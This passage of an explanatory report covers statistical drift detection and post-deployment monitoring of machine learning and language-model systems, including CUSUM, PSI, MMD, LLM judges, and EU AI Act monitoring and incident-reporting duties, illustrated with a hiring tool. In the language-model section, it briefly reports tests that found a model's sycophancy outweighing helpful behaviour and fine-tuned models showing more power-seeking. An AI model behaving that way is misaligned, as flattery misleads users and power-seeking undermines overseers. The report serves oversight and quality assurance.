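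CUSUM requires the company to decide beforehand what size of shift it wants to find. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) presented in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, doesn't require a guess about how quickly changes happen. It keeps a list of recent results whose length depends on the data. In software such as scikit-multiflow, each result is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. As results come in, the algorithm splits the list into older and newer parts at many points, and if the two averages differ by more than a limit ε, it discards the older part. The list therefore grows while performance is stable, which makes the average more precise, and shrinks after a change, so that old results don't hide new ones.

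In the basic version, the limit is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is now the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step. With a δ of 5%, the averages must differ by about 15 percentage points to trigger an alarm when each part has 500 results, and by about 9 points when each has 1,500. A refined version that uses the variance of the results needs less data, but at 100 labelled CVs a week the hiring company would still do better with CUSUM. ADWIN suits systems whose predictions can be checked quickly and automatically, such as one that predicts tomorrow's hospital admissions.

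### Comparing new data with old

Banks have long faced the problem of late labels. A bank that predicts which customers will default within 12 months has to wait 12 months to check its predictions (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). In the meantime, it checks whether its current customers still resemble the ones it used to build the model.

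The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts customers into bands, for example by income or credit score, and compares the share in each band now (p) with the share when it built the model (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The index is zero if no band's share has changed, and each change adds to it. Suppose the hiring company sorts applicants by the score its tool gives them.

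| Score band | Expected share (q) | Observed share (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 50–69 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70–100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.063 |

The index is about 0.06. Under a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean that the model needs rebuilding. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to a 1994 work by Lewis. By this rule, the hiring company would do nothing, even though the tool, with a cut-off of 70, now shortlists 30% of applicants instead of 20%, giving recruiters 50% more candidates to read.

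The rule of thumb also doesn't account for how many people the company measured. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. For three bands, the product would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. The product is about 63 with 1,000 applicants, so the change is almost certainly real, but it is about 3 with 50 applicants, so the same shares could easily be due to chance. Potgieter and colleagues propose a different test, in which the company first decides how far any band may move and then tests for a larger shift.

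The PSI depends on where the company draws the bands. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the individual scores instead. For every possible score, it compares the share of old applicants at or below that score with the share of new ones, and reports the largest gap. In the example, 50% of the old applicants and 40% of the new ones scored below 50, so the gap is at least 0.10. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap above about

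1.36 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.06

would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so this test also detects the change.

Both methods look at one number at a time. A CV has many features, and the combination can change even if each feature keeps its usual distribution. For example, the shares of nurses and of recent graduates might stay the same while far more of the nurses are recent graduates. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect changes like this. The company converts each CV into a list of numbers and chooses a formula, called a kernel, that scores the similarity of any two lists. It then calculates

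MMD² = average similarity among old CVs + average similarity among new CVs − 2 × average similarity between old and new CVs

If both groups come from the same population, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages were 0.60 among old CVs, 0.58 among new ones and 0.50 between the groups, the result would be 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To test whether chance could explain 0.18, the company shuffles all the CVs into two random groups and recalculates the result, repeating both steps, say, 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffles give 0.18 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. Dolin and colleagues consider MMD effective for data with many features, but warn that it needs a suitable kernel.

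The company can also train a second model to tell old CVs from new ones, a technique also used to estimate the distance d in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem. It might take 1,000 CVs from each period, train the second model on half and test it on the other half. An accuracy above about 53% on the 1,000 test CVs would suggest a real difference. This method also lets the company examine which features the second model relied on. If it relied mostly on missing dates, the cause may be a faulty parser rather than a new kind of applicant.

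All these tests compare two fixed sets of data, but a provider can repeat them and plot the results on a CUSUM chart. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) did this with MMD to find when new recordings began to differ from those used in development. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) compared a chart with three-standard-deviation limits and a CUSUM chart on medical images in simulated clinics. The three-standard-deviation limits worked well for picking out single unusual images. CUSUM worked better for gradual drift in daily batches of, for example, 100 images, and detected the simulated changes within a few days.

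None of these comparisons uses correct answers, so they can't detect pure concept drift.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A provider that finds a shift in its data still doesn't know how the shift affected accuracy. There are several methods for estimating the effect without new labels, but each relies on an assumption instead.

Importance weighting uses the model's errors on earlier, labelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the idea, which is to give more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. Suppose the hiring company has labels for 800 engineers and 200 nurses from last year, and 60% of this year's applicants are nurses. Nurses have become three times as common (60% against 20%) and engineers half as common (40% against 80%), so each old nurse gets a weight of 3 and each old engineer a weight of 0.5. The estimated accuracy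 is

(800 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 200 × 3 × 0.80) / (800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3) = 0.86

This matches the true figure of 86% from the earlier example. The method assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed and that the old data include some of every kind of case. If last year's data contained no nurses, no weight could make up for their absence.

An example from du Pisanie and colleagues shows how the first assumption can fail. Suppose a credit model rates people with several recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then runs an enquiry on everybody for marketing. The model now rates everyone as riskier, although nobody has become more likely to default. The same number of enquiries now means less risk than before, so weighting the old cases would give the wrong answer.

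Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right in, for example, 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. If a calibrated hiring model is 95% confident about 600 applicants and 70% confident about 400, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) points out that calibration often breaks down when the data shift, which is when the provider needs the estimate. The study therefore adds a second signal, dispersity, which measures how widely the predictions are spread over the possible answers. A model that confidently gave every applicant the same answer would have high confidence but low dispersity.

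Calibrated probabilities can also provide an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the tool shortlists 170 of 1,000 applicants, whose average probability of being suitable is 50%, and rejects 830, whose average is 3%. The shortlist should then contain about 85 suitable applicants and the rejected group about 25, so the estimated sensitivity is 85/110, or 77%. This estimate depends heavily on the 3%. If 6% of the rejected applicants were actually suitable, that group would contain about 50 suitable people, and sensitivity would be only 63%.

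Rare outcomes make such errors more likely because a model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for the rare class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence scores separately for each class. They report accurate estimates of several measures, including the F1 score and the AUC, under a range of shifts.

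A provider can also compare the model's answers with those of another model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) blends the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and uses the blend in place of the correct answers. The more often the original model's predictions match the blend, the higher its estimated accuracy. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If both undervalue career changers, their predictions will match and the estimate will be too high.

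A provider can simulate many shifts before release, measure the model's accuracy under each, and train a second model to predict that accuracy from the first model's outputs. The predictions are reliable only if the real shifts resemble the simulated ones.

### Monitoring systems built on language models

Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposals because they consider monitoring unsolved even for simpler predictive models. Language models are harder to monitor because their outputs are often free text with no single correct answer, and because a supplier can change the model while the applicants and the right answers stay the same. Providers commonly respond by repeatedly asking the model a fixed set of questions, grading samples of real outputs and watching how users react.

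#### Fixed questions on a schedule

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made this approach widely known. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Half of the numbers in the test were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it scored about 50%. On a list of only composite numbers, it would have seemed nearly perfect. The June version also no longer reasoned step by step when asked to, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Recording response length and how often the model gave each answer, as well as accuracy, would therefore have provided a strong clue to the cause. OpenAI had released the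 two as separate versions, so the study doesn't show an unannounced change. *ChatLog*, another project that began in 2023, asked ChatGPT the same benchmark questions every month and some of them every day.

More recent evidence suggests that a model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two sets of test conversations with ChatGPT-5, run through the same API name in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by about the same ratio. Different teams ran the two tests, so some of the difference could come from the procedure. But the results for an older model, GPT-4o, stayed about the same, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the likelier explanation.

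Companies now automate such tests. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for business chatbots that runs its full set of tests every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system treats this as drift and drafts a corrected prompt for a person to review. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring how many outcomes change between two versions:

D = share of fixed requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

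If 30 of the hiring company's 1,000 fixed CVs cross the cut-off after an update, D is 3%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the company should look at the 30 CVs before it decides what to do.

It also needs to know how much D varies when nothing has changed, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends measuring this variation with a null test, which compares two runs of the same model. If two runs of the old version already disagree on 2.5% of the CVs, a D of 3% is weak evidence of drift. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from the model under test, not from the model that graded its answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better grader would. The added questions have to be new, because Kaplan counts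 six rewordings of one question as a single unit.

Kaplan made two small models worse by training them on varying shares of harmful medical advice, then tested them for power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. With step-by-step reasoning on, one model seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The tests measured safety, not accuracy, but the lesson applies to the hiring tool. If its supplier or its own engineers shorten the model's reasoning to save money, earlier results with full reasoning may no longer hold.

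Chauvin and colleagues estimate that asking a model 100 algebra questions every hour would cost about $332 a year, while tracking first-token probabilities, as they did with the 189 API services, would cost $0.14. Tracking probabilities was also better at detecting small changes. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. Where they are available, the hiring company could track them and run its 1,000 CVs only when the probabilities shift.

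#### Grading samples of real outputs

Fixed questions can't reveal that users have started asking for something new, so a provider has to sample recent outputs and grade them. People can grade a few hundred, but many companies use another language model, known as a judge, for larger volumes.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, combines a cheap judge with a more expensive one. The cheap judge scores every output, and the expensive judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. In simplified form:

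estimated quality = average cheap score + average of (expensive score − cheap score) in the sample

If the cheap judge gives 10,000 outputs an average of 0.90, and the expensive judge scores 200 of them 0.05 lower on average, the estimate is 0.85. Li tracks this estimate separately for each topic. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of outputs. For the hiring tool, this is a reason to keep separate charts for nurses and engineers.

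The judge itself can change, since it usually runs on a supplier's servers too. *MOSS* (2026), which monitors search and recommendation systems, records the judge's identity, the average score and the share of alerts for every run, and compares them with two earlier periods. Li adds a fixed set of old outputs that people have already graded, called anchors, which the current judge regularly rescores. Changes to the product can't affect these outputs, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human grades, the judge must have changed.

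Li's monitor runs one alarm on new outputs and another on the anchors. If only the new-output alarm goes off, the monitor attributes the drift to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of outputs after the new-output alarm, the monitor attributes the drift to the judge, because a changed judge also makes the scores for new outputs unreliable. The monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs where Li replaced it with a newer version of the same model family, and in 110 of the 120 runs where Li gave it stricter instructions.

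A stable judge may still be a poor one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that writes notes of medical visits. Suppose a note leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. A judge whose criteria don't mention follow-up instructions could pass it. The paper cites a study in which eight judge designs were good at spotting added or altered facts but distinguished complete notes from notes with a missing fact little better than chance. If the software began to leave out more, its scores from such judges might hardly change.

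They therefore recommend that clinicians regularly review a random sample of new notes, including notes the judge has passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The provider can then plot the rate of disagreement between clinicians and the judge on a CUSUM chart. A rising rate could mean that the judge, the software or the mix of patients has changed, so an alarm should prompt an investigation of all three.

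#### Signals from users

Users provide a third source of evidence at little cost. For the hiring tool, the company could record how often recruiters overrule a score, how long they spend on each candidate, and how many applicants complain. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally fails to do so. Ordinary technical monitoring doesn't detect the fault, because the software reports no errors and responds at its usual speed. Satisfaction scores eventually dip, but by the time anyone recognises the pattern, the fault has been affecting customers for weeks.

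User signals are also ambiguous. If recruiters overrule 12% of scores instead of 8%, the tool may have got worse, or a new manager may have told them to be more critical. A fall to 4% might mean better scores or less careful recruiters. And if recruiters see only the shortlist, a fault that made the tool reject more good nurses might not change the overrule rate.

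## How far can drift detection be trusted?

Monitoring that uses only the inputs can't detect pure concept drift, and no better algorithm can remove this limit.

In a simplified example, a hiring tool shortlists every applicant with a particular certificate and rejects everyone else. The employer then redesigns the job, and the certificate no longer indicates who is suitable.

| | Last year | This year |
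|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the certificate (shortlisted) | 600 | 600 |
| Suitable people among them | 450 | 300 |
| Applicants without it (rejected) | 400 | 400 |
| Unsuitable people among them | 350 | 200 |
| Correct results | 800 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, but the CVs and the tool's outputs look the same as before, so PSI, MMD and every other statistic calculated from them stay the same. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the drop either, because the model calculates it from the CV.

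Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, a provider can't work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data unless it makes an assumption that determines P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input.

Different assumptions about the cause of drift can lead to opposite conclusions about accuracy. Suppose the share of applicants with the certificate rises from 60% to 78%. Perhaps more people have taken the course, while 75% of applicants with the certificate and 12.5% of those without it are still suitable. Accuracy has then fallen from 80% to 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5%, or about 78%. Alternatively, perhaps the share of applicants who are suitable has risen from 50% to 80%. If the tool is still right about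 90% of suitable applicants and 70% of unsuitable ones, as it was last year, its accuracy has risen to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. The mix of CVs is identical in both cases, so labels are needed to tell whether the tool has got worse or better.

How much this matters depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tables of personal or financial data because these tables lack important variables. Changes in the inputs are more common with images, since people label the same picture consistently. A hiring or credit tool is therefore probably more exposed to changes in P(Y|X) than software that reads scans.

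Input monitoring is still worthwhile. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) tested five types of model on data built from five real-world sources, including electricity and weather records. For four of the five types, changes in the inputs tended to harm performance slightly more than changes in P(Y|X), even though they had made some of the P(Y|X) changes artificially strong.

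### Tests of input monitoring

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known early comparison of drift detectors. It compared them on two standard image collections altered in many ways, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing one category. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 new images. The best detector applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the model's output probabilities. The table shows how often it detected shifts of different sizes.

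| New images | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

The detectors also reported a clear shift when the new pictures showed objects from different angles, but the model classified the objects just as well as before.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a model that detects 14 findings. The model's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but a monitor that tracked changes in both the images and the model's outputs detected the shift after a delay.

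Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to discover data drift. But a provider's main concern under Article 15 is performance, and a stable AUC may just mean that the model still works well on the changed data. The better reason to monitor the inputs too is that the performance figure may be misleading. When a further experiment changed the mix of hospital sites, scores for single findings moved more than the averages did. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and a change in patients or in how doctors write can make such labels less accurate.

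The monitor's sensitivity varied between groups of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of the new images with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of men, even when they replaced half the sample.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared drift monitors on two public models, using chest X-rays altered in 30 ways, such as blur and brightness at three strengths each. One monitor applied MMD to the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the outputs, and raised an alarm in 97% of cases. Another applied MMD to the outputs and raised an alarm in 52%.

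The first monitor's higher alarm rate did not make it better. In six further tests, Badea and colleagues changed the internal representation only in directions that the last layer ignores, so no output changed beyond rounding error. The first monitor raised an alarm in all six and the second in none. Both models tested had fallen short of the quality the researchers required in advance, but two better models gave the same result.

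Which signal best predicted harm depended on how harm was measured. A signal from the model's internal representation best predicted a fall in AUC, while signals from its outputs best predicted the increase in the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, counted as 0 or 1). A provider that declares its system's sensitivity should therefore check that its monitor responds to falls in sensitivity, which requires labelled data.

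*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared detectors on simulated data where the type of change was known. A detector that used only inputs gave no false alarms but missed every pure change in P(Y|X). Detectors that track a model's errors can find such changes, but they also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Oda's method, which uses inputs and labels together, made no mistakes in 40 runs, although it needed 500 to 1,650 cases to react. The simulations were simple, and with only 40 runs the true error rate could be as high as 9%.

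### False alarms against delay

The figures below use a standard approximation to show how much longer detection takes when a provider makes false alarms rarer. They are for the CUSUM chart from the earlier example, with 100 labelled CVs a week and a normal error rate of 10%.

| Alarm limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 weeks | 4 weeks |
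| 3 | 119 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 340 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 940 weeks | 10 weeks |

Raising h from 2 to 5 makes false alarms about 24 times rarer but delays detection by six weeks. For a tool that scores 200,000 applicants a year and makes three extra errors per 100, that delay means about 700 more wrong results. The higher setting may still be better if each alarm triggers an expensive investigation. Staff also stop taking alarms seriously when they receive many false ones.

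Detectors differ in how they balance speed against false alarms. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors that use labels on 16 datasets. In one of their preliminary tests, ADWIN took an average of 518 cases to detect a change and gave a false alarm about every 9,700 cases. CUSUM took 2,858 cases and gave a false alarm about every 91,000. ADWIN missed 40% of changes altogether, and CUSUM missed 60%. The results also depended on the model whose errors the detector tracked. For example, the detector DDM had the least frequent false alarms with one model and the most frequent with another. No detector was best on every measure, although all of them ran on default settings, which probably worsened some detectors' results.

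Small samples also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Alarms were more frequent with 50 cases because random variation alone then gives a PSI of roughly 9/50 = 0.18 for ten bands, close to the alarm limit of 0.2.

Watching many features multiplies the problem. If the hiring company tests 20 unrelated features every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is

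1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of features, so each test gets a threshold of 0.25%. The weekly chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%, which still means two or three false alarms a year. But each test then needs about 1.9 times as many cases to detect the same shift.

### How many labelled cases does it take?

Labels avoid the basic limit, but a provider needs a lot of them. Suppose a system's normal error rate is 6%, and the provider wants to notice a rise to 9%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard deviations on the normal curve, and the number of labelled cases is

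n = ((1.645 × √(0.06 × 0.94) + 0.84 × √(0.09 × 0.91)) / 0.03)² ≈ 440

In 440 cases, the provider would expect about 26 errors at the old rate of 6% and 40 at the new one. It would raise the alarm at 35. The calculation assumes that the 6% is known exactly and that the provider tests only once, at the end. Testing every week with the same limit would produce more false alarms.

A large deployer might collect 440 labels in days. An employer that receives ten applications a week would need 44 weeks, even if it labelled every one. If it judged suitability by performance six months into the job, it would wait almost a year and a half for the result, and it would have no labels for applicants it didn't hire.

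Detecting drift takes much longer for small groups. If one applicant in ten is over 55, the employer needs 4,400 applications to collect 440 from this group, which takes about eight and a half years. In the first 44 weeks it would receive only 44, enough for an 80% chance of noticing a problem only if the group's error rate rises from 6% to about 17%. Changes in sensitivity also take longer to detect, because only suitable applicants count towards it.

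The provider can shorten the wait by pooling labels from many customers. Fifty employers of this size would together supply 440 cases in less than a week. But the pooled figure could hide a serious decline at one employer.

### Labels that are missing or that the system has changed

Some outcomes remain unknown however long the deployer waits. An employer sees how the people it hires perform, but not how rejected applicants would have performed. In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 80 of 100 suitable applicants and 90 unsuitable ones, so 47% of its shortlist was suitable. If it later shortlisted only 60 of 100 suitable applicants and 68 unsuitable ones, its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 60%, but the suitable share of the shortlist would still be 47%. The employer could not detect the fall in sensitivity from its records of shortlisted applicants.

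Lenders have the same problem. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) used records of 1.37 million loans, all to applicants the lender had accepted. Outcomes typically took 12 to 36 months to arrive, and monitoring without labels was a poor substitute. A model trained on loans from 2008 triggered the most severe alert every year from 2011 because borrowers and the economy had changed. From 2012, the combined alert score was at its maximum whether or not Solozobov had added further disturbances to the data.

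A system can also change the outcomes its provider scores it against. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients will deteriorate unless they are treated early. The model flags 80 of them, and prompt treatment saves 40 of those from deteriorating. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%, and the 40 successes count as false alarms. If staff responded better and saved 60 patients, its apparent sensitivity would fall to 50%. The effect can also make a model look better than it is, as when sepsis alerts prompt the tests and antibiotics that define a recorded case.

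These distortions become feedback loops when the provider retrains the model on the records. The hospital's flagged patients usually do well because they are treated, but the retrained model would learn only that they do well, and would give similar patients lower scores. In hiring, interviews soon expose the mistake if the tool overrates career changers, but if it underrates them, the employer never invites them and the records contain no evidence of the mistake. Retraining on past hires therefore tends to correct wrongful acceptances and entrench wrongful rejections, which is one form of the biased feedback that Article 15 requires providers to reduce.

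### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for missing labels is a random audit, in which recruiters assess some rejected applicants, mixed with shortlisted ones, without seeing the scores. At the rates in the earlier example (830 rejections per 1,000 applicants, 20 of them suitable), an audit of 400 rejections would uncover about ten suitable people and take 33 hours at five minutes each. The sensitivity estimate would still be rough, with a plausible range of about 71% to 91%.

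An audit of CVs also yields only the recruiters' opinion. To learn how rejected applicants would have performed, the employer would have to hire some of them, just as a bank would have to lend to some people its model turns down and accept the extra defaults. A hospital could harm patients by withholding useful alerts at random. It can instead begin with a shadow deployment, in which the model runs but staff don't see its alerts. This gives labels that the alerts haven't distorted, but it delays any benefit to patients, and the baseline becomes outdated as treatment and patients change.

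Providers can save money by choosing which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the new cases that look least like the old ones. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample. However, the method can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) warns that rules for selecting cases can themselves stop working when the data change. A provider that uses such a rule should also label some cases chosen at random.

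Delayed follow-up, such as checking each hire after a year, supplies outcomes that matter more than a recruiter's first impression, but it also delays drift detection. When Oda made labels arrive 1,000 cases late, detection of a change in P(Y|X) moved from 1,300 cases to 2,300. Some hires will also have left before the follow-up, and they may differ from those who stayed.

Labels can also save money after an alarm by showing what kind of change has occurred. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a change in P(Y|X) raised accuracy from 60% to 86% in one series. After a change in the inputs alone, retraining used 2,000 labels but raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

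## What monitoring does regulation require after deployment?

A drift alarm protects applicants or patients only if someone is required to watch for it and act on it. Articles 12, 19, 20, 26, 72 and 73 of the AI Act divide that work between the provider and the deployer. The 2026 amendment rewrote one paragraph of Article 72 and did not change the wording of the other five articles.

### Who has to notice, tell and act

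Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs that deployers control.

*Article 72*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the main duty. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that the system still meets the requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. Waiting for complaints is not enough. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks and, where relevant, cover interaction with other AI systems.

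Deployers have a lighter duty. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system based on the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Because the provider writes those instructions, it largely decides what deployers look for. If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also tell the authority and suspend use.

If a provider has reason to consider that its system no longer conforms, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and to inform deployers.

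Suppose the hiring tool had a sensitivity of 88% at release, above the company's minimum of 85%. The supplier then updates the language model, and the new version gives lower scores to CVs with a career break. About 30% of suitable applicants have one. Sensitivity falls to 48% for them and stays at 88% for everyone else, so the overall figure is

0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 48% = 76%

| Who | Duty | How it could fail |
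|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Provide the information and access promised in the written agreement (Article 25) | The agreement doesn't mention updates |
| Employer | Monitor as instructed, and inform the hiring company (Article 26) | Recruiters see only the shortlist |
| Hiring company | Collect and analyse performance data (Article 72) | Employers don't send outcomes |
| Hiring company | Correct the tool and inform employers (Article 20) | It never set a minimum to compare the result with |
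| Hiring company | Report a serious incident (Article 73) | It decides that the harm isn't serious |
| Authority | Take appropriate measures within seven days of the report (Article 73) | It receives no report |

The employer probably won't be the first to notice the fault, because a shortlist with too few candidates who have taken career breaks looks much like any other. The hiring company could find it by rescoring its fixed set of CVs after the update, if enough of them contain a career break. At 76%, the tool is clearly below the company's own minimum, so Article 20 applies. If the company had set no minimum before release, it could argue that 76% was still "appropriate". Whether monitoring can trigger Article 20 therefore depends on decisions the provider made during testing.

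Article 20 covers the system and its conformity. It doesn't expressly require anyone to find and reconsider the applicants the tool wrongly rejected, although good logs would make that possible.

### When a fall in accuracy becomes a serious incident

Providers do not have to report most drops in accuracy to an authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, and treats a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. But the provider has to report a malfunction only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed in Article 3: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that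 protect fundamental rights.

A hiring tool is likely to cause only the last of these. The European Commission interprets it as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", and gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Act doesn't contain that limit. The Commission added it to keep authorities from receiving reports that call for no action.

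This example is a borderline case for reporting. More women than men take career breaks, so the faulty update might amount to indirect sex discrimination, and it could affect many applicants if many employers use the tool. If the update had lowered scores at random instead, the tool would have rejected just as many suitable people, but the company would probably not have to report it.

*Article 73*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets short deadlines. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act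 unpacked #30* (2025), the draft guidance makes the deployer responsible for reporting if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This can conflict with the duty to correct faults immediately, because rolling back the language model changes the configuration an authority might want to examine. The company can probably satisfy both duties by saving the faulty configuration and its logs, notifying the authority, and then rolling back.

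The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If one company developed both the general-purpose model and the hiring tool, the report goes to the Commission's AI Office instead. Providers of medical devices report only fundamental-rights incidents under the AI Act, because device law has its own system for reporting harm to patients.

In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) noted that the Commission had not published the final guidance and that only some member states had notified their contact points for the Act.

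### The monitoring plan and the disputed start date

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, with a list of elements to include, by 2 February 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaces that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. According to its recitals, the template is voluntary and providers should be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. If the Commission issues the guidance on the last permitted day, the hiring company will have three months to use it before the high-risk duties begin.

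The start date for Articles 72 and 73 themselves is less clear. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they keep the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert reads the amendment this way for regulated products such as medical devices in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. But Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the same as for the other high-risk duties.

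The central bank's dates make more practical sense. Article 72 requires providers to check continuing compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed. The exemption for older systems in Article 111 also supports those dates. Read literally, it covers every hiring tool on the market today and exempts them from the whole Regulation, not just Chapter III. A cautious provider could already report serious incidents, but an authority would struggle to penalise a provider that didn't.

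### Changes that require a new assessment

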